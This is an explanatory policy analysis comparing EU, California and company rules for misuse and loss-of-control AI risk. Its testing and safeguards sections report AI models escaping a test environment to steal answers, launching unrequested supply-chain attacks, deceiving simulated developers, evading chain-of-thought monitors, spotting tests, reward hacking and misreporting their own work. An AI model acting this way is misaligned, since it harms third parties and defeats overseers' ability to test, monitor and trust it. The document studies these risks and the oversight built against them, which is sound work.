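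The two weapons thresholds lead to protections that an outsider could test by attacking the filters. For misaligned AI, Anthropic's own plan is mainly disclosure. It also recommends that every developer in the industry make a strong argument that its models will not commit such sabotage, which might be supported by measures including limits on what models can access, reviews of their code and evidence about their propensities. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but says it cannot guarantee that it will, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. It gives a similar warning about weapons, because attackers adapt.

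The misalignment threshold improves on a pure capability test because it more closely reflects how control would be lost. It depends partly on how heavily people rely on a model and how much access they give it, so the same model could be above the threshold in Anthropic's research department and below it in a school. But it is less precise, because it uses phrases such as "highly relied on" and "moderate capacity" without giving numbers.

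Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research partly in numbers. A cost is competitive if it is within a factor of five. To explain a doubled pace, Anthropic supposes that AI developers normally gain a factor of 9 in a year, from 3 times more computing power and 3 times more efficient algorithms. Two years at that rate would give a factor of 81, so a doubled pace means gaining a factor of 81 in one year. The pace must be double the fastest rate over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must plausibly be a substantial cause of the speed-up.

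The policy's most precisely defined threshold therefore matters a great deal for loss of control, which counts against the idea that only misuse can be defined precisely. But the threshold is defined by the speed of research, and Anthropic could measure that perfectly and still learn little about whether it could shut its models down. The threshold also comes late, and Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured ones might be sensible. It isn't only about loss of control, since the matching recommendations also cover misuse by users backed by powerful states.

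### Thresholds that companies have declared reached

The clearest declaration that a model has reached a danger threshold concerns cyber capability. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical cyber threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level.

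Before the formal designation, OpenAI had already paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and stopped many Astra projects until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also begun rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported.

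OpenAI wrote that the evidence about Astra's capabilities and a breach it had disclosed in July together added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. In the breach, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. This was a loss of control as well as a cyberattack. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts thought the models might already have entered a risk category for which OpenAI's policy required a pause. A threshold that looks like a misuse threshold helped prompt work on loss of control, while the loss-of-control tiers played no visible part.

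The top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* very likely corresponds to the Critical level. If it does, the designation puts Astra in the highest published tier, and Measure 4.1 requires OpenAI to add a tier above it.

Misuse thresholds also leave room for judgment. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. The two statements are compatible, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its rarest expert. But Anthropic has to decide where substantial help ends and replacement begins, and it is judging its own product.

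The company has had similar trouble with its threshold for automated research, called AI R&D-4. In February, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its public log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. If the model had, the company would have had to make a written case on how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic added that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk even though the model had not crossed the threshold.

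OpenAI, by contrast, says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Anthropic's extra report may have been just as good for safety in this case. But a company that records a threshold as "not crossed" and does extra work voluntarily can more easily drop that work later.

### What becomes a legal duty in California

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so which document counts as the framework has legal consequences. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in compliance frameworks separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it describes as voluntary. If Anthropic's filters were less robust than the policy promises, that alone would not breach SB 53 unless the compliance framework contains the same promise.

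The duty to comply therefore mostly does not cover the two companies' best-known promises. The Critical threshold that led to so much disruption at OpenAI is in the *Preparedness Framework*, but only the matching tier in the governance framework is directly binding under SB 53.

The voluntary policies still have some legal weight. Section 22757.12(e) forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic claimed to log all its critical AI development and knew that it didn't, the claim could violate the law even though the promise to keep logs was voluntary. The law exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. A company that openly calls its loss-of-control thresholds exploratory runs little risk of violating this rule.

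OpenAI's framework shows how unequal the resulting duties are. If the company released a model that had reached the second CBRN tier, without adding safeguards or writing a justification, California could cite OpenAI's promise to document why the remaining risk is acceptable. It could also cite the tier's definition, which refers to novices and a 2021 baseline, and the company's own test results. The same promise would apply to a model that had reached the second loss-of-control tier, but OpenAI could dispute that the model had reached it, because the tier's wording is unclear and, according to the company, may change.

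OpenAI's framework treats loss of control and CBRN unequally, but the gap is narrower than the tiers alone suggest. Its firmest promises are procedural and cover both risks equally. OpenAI will test models before deployment, record its reasons, and review the framework at least once a year. The CBRN section also does not commit OpenAI to any particular safeguard, so a prosecutor who proved that a model had reached the tier would still have to show that the company's response fell short of its own flexible standard.

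Anthropic's policy draws a sharper contrast between misuse and misaligned AI. If its compliance framework followed the same pattern, SB 53 would require Anthropic to maintain working filters against weapons misuse, but for misaligned AI it would mostly require an accurate report. A developer that wants to limit its legal exposure has a reason to write its framework this way, and SB 53 does little to discourage it. New York's stricter requirement for detail may discourage it more once it takes effect.

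### Whether vague wording helps the regulator

A defender of the Code could reply that vague wording on loss of control gives the regulator more power, because it lets the AI Office ask for whatever current research makes possible. When a promise is precise, as with the pathogen study, a company can stop once it has done what it promised.

The Code offers some support for this. It requires a state-of-the-art framework, and Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond the best practice developers already accept. A signatory must justify its tiers and be able to explain to the AI Office why it chose a practice it presents as state of the art. The Code's precautionary principle applies particularly to risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and loss of control fits that description fairly well.

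The standard can also put pressure on one company when another improves its thresholds. Anthropic has published a threshold that considers a model's access and people's reliance on it, so OpenAI may now find it harder to argue that tiers based only on ability and stealth are at the forefront.

But the state-of-the-art standard applies to every risk. A developer with a precise CBRN tier must meet that standard as well as its own commitments, so the standard gives loss of control no advantage. The state of the art is also harder to identify for loss of control. If the AI Office rejects a company's tier, it has to explain what a better one would look like, and specialists may disagree. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good risk assessment.

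The requirement that tiers be measurable is probably the AI Office's better tool. If a tier is too vague to measure, the Office can object on the basis of the document alone, without proving anything about the model. That would help with loss of control by making the wording more precise, which is the opposite of what the reply recommends.

The reply mostly fails in California, where SB 53 has no state-of-the-art requirement and vague wording leaves the developer discretion. A developer has to describe how it approaches incorporating recognised standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and an accurate description of a modest approach would probably satisfy that.

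The EU standard could eventually be strengthened by a different kind of threshold, shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model passed a limit, and the criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, capability matters for loss of control regardless of a model's tendencies, and the Code's drafters had a better reason to insist on capability tiers than the two-model example suggests.

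The proposal would tie safeguards to the state of human oversight, which is much closer to the Code's definition of loss of control than autonomy or research skill is. Measure 4.1 would already let a signatory add such a metric to its tiers. The limits are less convincing, because OpenAI wants to base them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because the company calculated them with internal code. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

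## Testing models for each risk

A threshold is only useful if someone can tell when a model has reached it. The Code requires tests for all four of its specified risks and sets the same standard for each, while SB 53 mostly lets developers choose their tests. Testers have a much clearer idea of how to meet the Code's standard for misuse than for loss of control. They can copy what a determined attacker would do with a model, but they have no reliable way to check that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere.

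### What the Code requires of a test

Measure 3.2 requires a signatory to test what a model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has, using at least state-of-the-art methods. Samwald and colleagues give examples of suitable methods. Human uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who don't, mainly measure misuse risk. Model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw such as deceptiveness, mainly help assess loss-of-control risk. Question sets, simulations and red-teaming (attacks on the model by friendly testers) can help assess both.

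Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers might find behaviour they didn't expect. This is probably more important for loss of control than for misuse. Biologists know roughly which steps a would-be attacker finds hard, so they can write test questions about those steps. It is much harder to list in advance the ways a model might get around its overseers.

Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, or working out the steps by which a model could lead to harm. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities paired with a range of losses in euros. A signatory could therefore give a numerical range for CBRN and a single word for loss of control and comply on both, if it used state-of-the-art methods for each. That may be reasonable, because nobody has good data on how often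 models escape control and cause a disaster, and an invented percentage would be worse than a word such as "moderate".

Appendix 3 sets the detailed standard for tests in the full assessment that a signatory must carry out at least before release. It does not cover lighter automated tests during development. Tests must have internal validity, meaning the results are accurate in the test setting. Large samples, repeated runs and checks for leaked test questions help achieve this. Tests must also be reproducible by other researchers and have external validity, meaning the results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. External validity is difficult to achieve for any risk, especially when the model may be able to distinguish a test from real work.

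Signatories to the Code must test their safeguards as well as their models. They have to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether they have been "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", and how likely they are to become less effective. The quoted wording covers both misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person usually attacks the safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, while in loss of control the model might switch off its own monitor.

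### Staff, time and outside evaluators

Testers must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Samwald and colleagues suggest they have a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a record of designing a recognised evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. In a new field, equivalent experience from study or a closely related field is enough. A specialist in deceptive models might need this allowance, while a virologist could easily have three years of relevant work.

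Testers must have enough time, computing power and engineering help. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This isn't a fixed minimum, but a signatory that gave its testers only three days would need to explain why.

Testers also need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its chain of thought and internal activity. This access is particularly useful when testing for loss-of-control risk, because someone who sees only a model's answers has little chance of telling an honest answer from a strategic one.

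Signatories must normally bring in independent external evaluators for each risk. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier model that counts as a safe reference. They can also skip it if they searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

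Both exceptions could excuse more outside testing for loss of control than for misuse. Qualified evaluators may be harder to find for loss of control because the field is younger. To show that a model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, a signatory relies partly on comparing their scores on lightweight benchmarks. A lower score often means that a model would be less useful to an attacker, but it doesn't mean that the model is more obedient. The signatory must also know of no difference in the model's tendencies that would materially increase the risk, but it may be unaware of one because it hasn't looked.

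Measure 3.5 continues outside testing after release. Unless the "similarly safe" exception applies, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, a version with the fewest safeguards, and any available chain of thought. The signatory normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### What SB 53 requires

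California's SB 53 has almost none of this detail. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer's commitments in that framework determine how much testing it must do, as they do for thresholds and safeguards. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so in the summary, unless it committed to using them in its framework.

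The Code also gives the regulator much more to check than California's law does. A signatory's report to the AI Office must explain how testers elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also include any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk. An official who reads the transcripts might notice a model remarking that it seems to be in a test, which a California official with only the published summary could not do.

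### Matching the attacker and catching the deceptive model

The Code's elicitation rules show the difference between the two risks. Under Appendix 3.2, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the signatory's own scenarios. They must also use state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging.

To test for misuse risk, testers can start from a description of the attacker. If the scenario involves a criminal group with six programmers and $50,000, they can give the model the tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that such a group could afford. They might misjudge what real criminals can do, but they can defend their choice with evidence about past attacks, and a regulator can use the same kind of evidence to dispute it.

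Developers already do some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practice with Appendix 3.2. It records cyber tests with flexible limits on the amount of text a model could process, and CBRN results based on five attempts at a task. Both practices make testers less likely to underestimate a model because they allowed it too little text or too few attempts.

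Testers have no comparable standard for deception. They can't base the level of testing on how deceptive a model is likely to be, because that is what the test is meant to measure. Samwald and colleagues mention some useful techniques, such as reading a model's reasoning and measuring its ability to evade oversight, but they don't prescribe a method or state how much remaining risk of deception is acceptable.

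Each of the obvious methods has a serious weakness:

- Reading the chain of thought works only if the model writes down what it is really doing. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade them, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions overall.
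- Fine-tuning a model on correct answers can bring out an ability that it was hiding. This makes it useful against sandbagging in a bioweapons test. But fine-tuning also changes a model's tendencies, so a tester who fine-tunes a model to see whether it seeks power may create the behaviour that the test was meant to detect.
- A more realistic test gives the model fewer clues. But models are also getting better at noticing clues, and testers can't be sure that they have removed them all.

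Some models can recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", where a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI amended its account of the alignment tests to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

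A model that can identify tests could appear much safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of long jobs that it doesn't identify as tests. If it identified none of 300 test runs, testers would expect to see about six failures and would almost certainly see at least one. If it identified nine in ten and behaved perfectly in those, the failure rate in testing would fall to 0.2%. Testers would then have a better than even chance of seeing no failures, although the model would be just as dangerous in real use.

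A clean result can also mean that a developer has fixed the particular faults it tests for. In OpenAI's own tests, several kinds of misbehaviour fell from a high rate in GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly zero in Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach, thought this suggested "whack-a-mole" rather than a solution to the underlying misalignment, Transformer reported. OpenAI's fixes may still be worth having, but they make the same tests less informative about failures that nobody has seen yet.

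The duty to minimise deception also protects misuse tests, since a model can deliberately underperform in those too. But misuse testers can also use other evidence, such as how the model performs after fine-tuning or how much it helps people in a laboratory.

### A laboratory trial of misuse risk

The best example of a test on people is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use language models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

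Only 5.2% of people with language models and 6.6% of those without them completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have reduced the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it.

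These results are good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no dangerous help. So few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. An attacker may also be more persistent and experienced than a volunteer.

The trial also shows how quickly such evidence goes out of date. The models were more than six months old when the results came out, and OpenAI has since released far more capable ones. A trial like this takes longer than 20 business days, so a developer that wanted a similar study before each release would have to delay the release or test an earlier version of the model.

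Even so, Hong and colleagues had a clear question to test. They knew what success looked like, could compare it with what people managed without a model, and did not have to worry much about whether the model knew it was in a trial. A model could in principle give worse advice on purpose, but it would have had to do so over weeks of ordinary conversation. The experiment is close to the one that OpenAI's second CBRN tier implies, except that OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021.

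### A simulation of loss-of-control risk

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a test of whether OpenAI's models would attack software outside their assignment without anyone asking them to. AISI built a simulation based on the incidents that summer in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests, and gave the models a difficult cybersecurity task.

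Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also used fake identities to deceive simulated developers. The attacks affected no live systems.

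AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. This check matters because misunderstanding vague instructions is a different problem from ignoring clear ones. The 29.2% figure appears to come from runs before the change, so Astra may have misunderstood the scope in some of those attacks.

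Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is better than not asking, but it is a poor safeguard if the model treats almost any reply as approval.

AISI identified simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave unusually well, or it might attack more freely because it thinks nothing real is at stake. After reviewing the transcripts and the earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that it was "possible" the model would attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. The test also ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block these attacks. The 29.2% therefore describes the model in one simulated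 setting without its normal safeguards, and does not estimate the chance that a customer's agent will attack someone.

The comparison between models has another weakness, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. The models appear to differ greatly in skill, judging by AISI's next major cyber test. In that test, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI told models to take control of part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol's rate of unrequested attacks may therefore be lower partly because it tried and failed more often. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned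 attack activity generally.

The Zero Energy test measured only capability, because the models were instructed to attack. It is relevant to misuse, but AISI did not examine uplift, meaning how much the models could help a human attacker. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's security design, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Misuse tests therefore have problems of external validity too, but testers can describe these problems and fix some of them, for instance by adding defenders to the next version. They can't fix simulation awareness in the same way, because they don't fully know which clues a model uses to recognise a simulation.

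Tests with capable agents can also cause the harm they are meant to detect. The Hugging Face breach began in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations. Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organisations after a configuration error left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour in one of its routine exercises, covering seven models and 122 runs. In October it described changes to the security of its evaluations. Under the Code, signatories are to take appropriate security measures when they give testers deeper access to a model. Such measures can conflict with realism, because a live internet connection makes a test more convincing but also more dangerous.

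### How well public benchmarks cover the risks

Trials and simulations are slow, so developers also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well six well-known benchmarks matched the Code. The benchmarks contained 194,955 questions in total, on subjects such as general knowledge, common sense and social bias.

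The researchers had experts label 597 of the questions by the Code's capabilities and propensities. They compared three language models with the experts and used the one that agreed best to label the whole collection. The Code does not map capabilities and propensities to its four risks, so the researchers did this by hand. By this count, 88.2% of the questions were relevant to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to CBRN, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control.

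It would be easy to read these figures as evidence that tests favour CBRN over loss of control by about four to one. The detailed counts don't support that reading:

| Risk | Questions counted | Questions closest to the risk | Most of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 3,396 | 17 on CBRN capability | Harmful use of capabilities; lawlessness |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 31 on offensive cyber capability | Lawlessness |
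| Loss of control | 844 | 31 on autonomy, self-reasoning and power-seeking | Misalignment, mostly questions from ethics exams |

Without the loosely related questions, all three risks have almost none left, and CBRN has fewer than loss of control. Even some of the 31 questions on loss of control are doubtful. For example, the 11 on self-reasoning test whether a model knows the limits of its own knowledge, which has little to do with escaping oversight. Correct answers in an ethics exam are also almost no evidence that a model would act on them.

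The strongest finding is that none of the questions tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, to replicate or improve itself, or to carry out AI research. A few labelling errors would not change that, but the result is unsurprising for general-knowledge benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues chose the six benchmarks from the tests that developers commonly cite, plus one newer benchmark, and acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations. Their survey of developers' documents lists a SecureBio test that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, but the six do not include it. The study therefore shows that a developer could not comply with the Code by reporting scores on popular benchmarks, but it provides little evidence of how developers divide their serious testing between the two risks.

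Newer work starts from safety benchmarks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks by the Code's four risks and tested 18 models. They also reworded the items and placed them in invented workplace settings, with documents and earlier messages, to make it harder for models to rely on having seen the questions before. They gave each model a safety score out of 100.

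Public tests for loss of control exist, but the evidence from them is still limited. In Emmerson and colleagues' test, two language models graded the answers that had no fixed scoring rule. Of the 12,039 answers that both models graded, only 550 concerned loss of control, compared with 1,884 for CBRN and 3,000 for cyber offence. These figures exclude answers with fixed scoring rules, so they are only a rough guide to the balance of the whole test. The researchers checked the grading against human judges on just five loss-of-control answers. They warn that coverage is uneven and that their scores do not measure legal compliance.

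The study's most useful result, which applies to every risk, is that counting only a model's worst answer to each reworded item, instead of its average, lowered scores by between 14 and 37 points. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from about 88 to 73, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 60 to 31. An attacker can keep rephrasing a request until something works, so for misuse the worst case is often the more relevant figure. For loss of control, it depends on the harm. An agent that does thousands of jobs a day will eventually meet the conditions that bring out its worst behaviour, so the worst case matters more than the average if the harm is irreversible.

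### The AI Office's tender

The AI Office has also issued a €9.08 million tender for outside help in assessing these risks. According to a forum post, the lots for CBRN and loss of control are worth €1.8 million each and the lot for cyber offence is worth €2 million, which would leave about €3.5 million for the other lots. These amounts are provisional because they come from the post, not the official contract notice.

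If the figures are right, the Office has budgeted as much for loss of control as for CBRN. The results may still be unequal, because a contractor working on CBRN can build on established methods such as uplift trials, while one working on loss of control may have to spend much of the money finding out which methods work. The cyber lot could help with misuse if the contractor tests models that are told to attack, or with loss of control if it tests models that attack without being told to.

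## Safeguards and security required once a threshold is reached

Once a model reaches a threshold, its developer must add protection or withhold the model. The Code imposes this duty in the same words for misuse and loss of control, but developers can prove much more about some safeguards than others. To test a weapons filter, they can pay people to attack it and count how many get through. They can also test whether a model can break out of a locked environment. But they cannot yet show convincingly that a model with real access to a customer's systems will behave well. In September 2026, OpenAI reported findings about GPT-6 Astra that make this harder to show.

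### Permission to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the signatory must deal with them before continuing. According to Samwald and colleagues, this involves withholding, restricting or recalling the model as necessary, adding safeguards, and then repeating the assessment.

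The duty covers development as well as release, which matters mostly for loss of control. Keeping a model off the market prevents most misuse, provided nobody steals the model, but it does much less to contain a model that could escape while the company is still training it. During training, however, a signatory may rely only on lighter tests to notice that it should stop.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 for reasons related to loss of control. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Sam Altman described the decision as normal, since the model would not have been good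 for users. OpenAI therefore had commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold the model, so the case is weak evidence that Measure 4.2 influenced the company.

### The Code's eight examples of safeguards

Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safeguards, which must at least be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how the developer releases the model. The measure's examples of such pressure are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals. A developer that lets people download the weights would find this standard hard to meet, because users can retrain the model and it runs without the company's filters.

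In both examples the pressure comes from people. A model can also work against its own safeguards, and the last of the eight example safeguards in Measure 5.1 is meant for that case. The table sorts all eight by the risk they address. This sorting is an interpretation, since the Code does not classify them this way.

| Example safeguard | Risk it serves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Both | Can remove weapons knowledge, or data that teaches a model to write misleading reasoning |
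| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Both, mostly misuse | Blocks dangerous questions and answers; can also catch an agent's unauthorised commands |
| Training the model to behave differently | Both | The Code's examples are refusals and unhelpful answers, but alignment training also fits |
| Staging access | Mostly misuse | Limits early access to vetted users; a slow release also gives time to notice misbehaviour |
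| Tools for other companies to use | Both | Depends on the tool |
| Quantitative guarantees about behaviour | Both | A proven limit would hold whether the user or the model caused the danger |
| Techniques for safe ecosystems of agents | Both, mostly loss of control | Identifies agents and monitors incidents between them |
| Emerging techniques | Mostly loss of control | Makes reasoning transparent; stops a model subverting its other safeguards |

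A signatory doesn't have to use any particular safeguard on the list. Nearly all of them could address both risks, so the list isn't weighted much toward misuse. The safeguards differ more in how mature they are than in which risk they address. Companies already use filters and refusal training in their public products, whereas Samwald and colleagues describe the techniques in the last row as "emerging". A developer can therefore copy established practice for misuse but may have to do original research to meet the same standard for loss of control.

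Misuse safeguards can also stop an agent that attacks without being instructed to. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened in a test environment. A filter that blocks exploit code works the same way whether a criminal requests the code or the model produces it unprompted. The filter is much less useful when the harmful action looks like ordinary work, such as deleting a log.

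### Safeguards under SB 53

SB 53 has no list of safeguards and no standard of robustness. A large developer owes only the safeguards that its own framework promises.

Before SB 53 existed, OpenAI had already tied firm safeguards to some risks but not others. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment once a model reaches the High level, and also during development at the Critical level. These requirements apply to three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Long-range autonomy, sandbagging, self-replication and undermining safeguards are only "research" categories, for which OpenAI was still working out threats and tests. A risk must be measurable to be tracked, so the difficulty of measuring loss of control probably helped keep most of it outside the safeguard requirements. The research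 group also includes nuclear and radiological risks, so OpenAI did not simply put misuse first.

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that the model had reached the high-risk cybersecurity threshold but that OpenAI had not added the safeguards against misalignment that its *Preparedness Framework* required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

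OpenAI interpreted the duty to guard against misalignment as depending on a capability that it had put in the research group the year before. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*. This may reduce disputes about which document binds the company, but it doesn't make autonomy easier to measure.

### From a CBRN threshold to release

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model gives people with basic laboratory training substantial help toward a known pathogen, enough to reach the company's CBRN threshold. The company plans to sell access to it through its own servers. It first trains the model to refuse requests for dangerous steps but still answer students' questions about vaccines.

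Refusals sometimes fail, so the company adds classifiers, which are smaller models that read each request and each answer. Checking answers is useful because an attacker can disguise a question as fiction or chemistry homework, but a usable protocol is harder to disguise. The classifiers will also block some legitimate virologists, so the company can check their identity and employer, then give them accounts with looser limits. OpenAI took a similar approach to Astra's cyber abilities, reserving advanced work for a group of testers at first and planning wider access for defenders later.

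Companies need several layers of safeguards because attackers can try again. Suppose a filter catches 99% of disguised requests for one dangerous step, and each try is independent. An attacker who makes 300 tries has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. If the company closes his account after the fifth blocked request, his chance falls to about 5%. Real attacks don't fit these assumptions exactly, since he can open new accounts and a disguise that works once will probably work again. But the company can measure these weaknesses and strengthen the layer that fails.

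Red-teaming provides much of the evidence about how well safeguards work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), people inside and outside the company tried to jailbreak Astra. OpenAI also ran automated attacks and checked whether jailbreaks from earlier testing still worked. It found Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long sessions. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk.

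The company in the example must now assess the risk again, allow a safety margin and decide whether to release. Its report to the AI Office must describe every safeguard, how it meets Measure 5.1 and its limitations. Red-teaming cannot prove that no jailbreak exists, and the filters are useless if someone steals the weights. But if a tester extracts a working protocol, the safeguards have clearly failed, and the AI Office could ask another expert to repeat the attack.

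### From a loss-of-control threshold to release

Now suppose the company wants to sell an agent that writes and runs software for days at a time. Tests show the agent works at expert level and can often hide its actions from monitors, so it has reached a loss-of-control tier. Training the agent to refuse harmful requests and vetting customers would do little to stop it from misbehaving while it works for an honest customer.

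The company starts with alignment training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards, and it may earn them in ways its developer didn't intend, such as by editing a test so that bad code passes. This is called reward hacking. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend cleaning out training tasks that reward such behaviour and penalising models that exploit their test environments. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and to set limits that block further training.

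There is some evidence that this kind of training works. In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But tests can miss problems that appear only in long jobs. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures in a long-running model that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

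### Monitoring the agent

Because training may fail, OpenAI also monitors the agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the company's system, which inspects the model's internal activity for each piece of text it generates. The system passes possible problems to automated investigators, which check the agent's actions and available reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or attempts to get around safeguards. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It has since extended misalignment monitoring to all customer use of Astra that involves tools, although this takes significant computing power.

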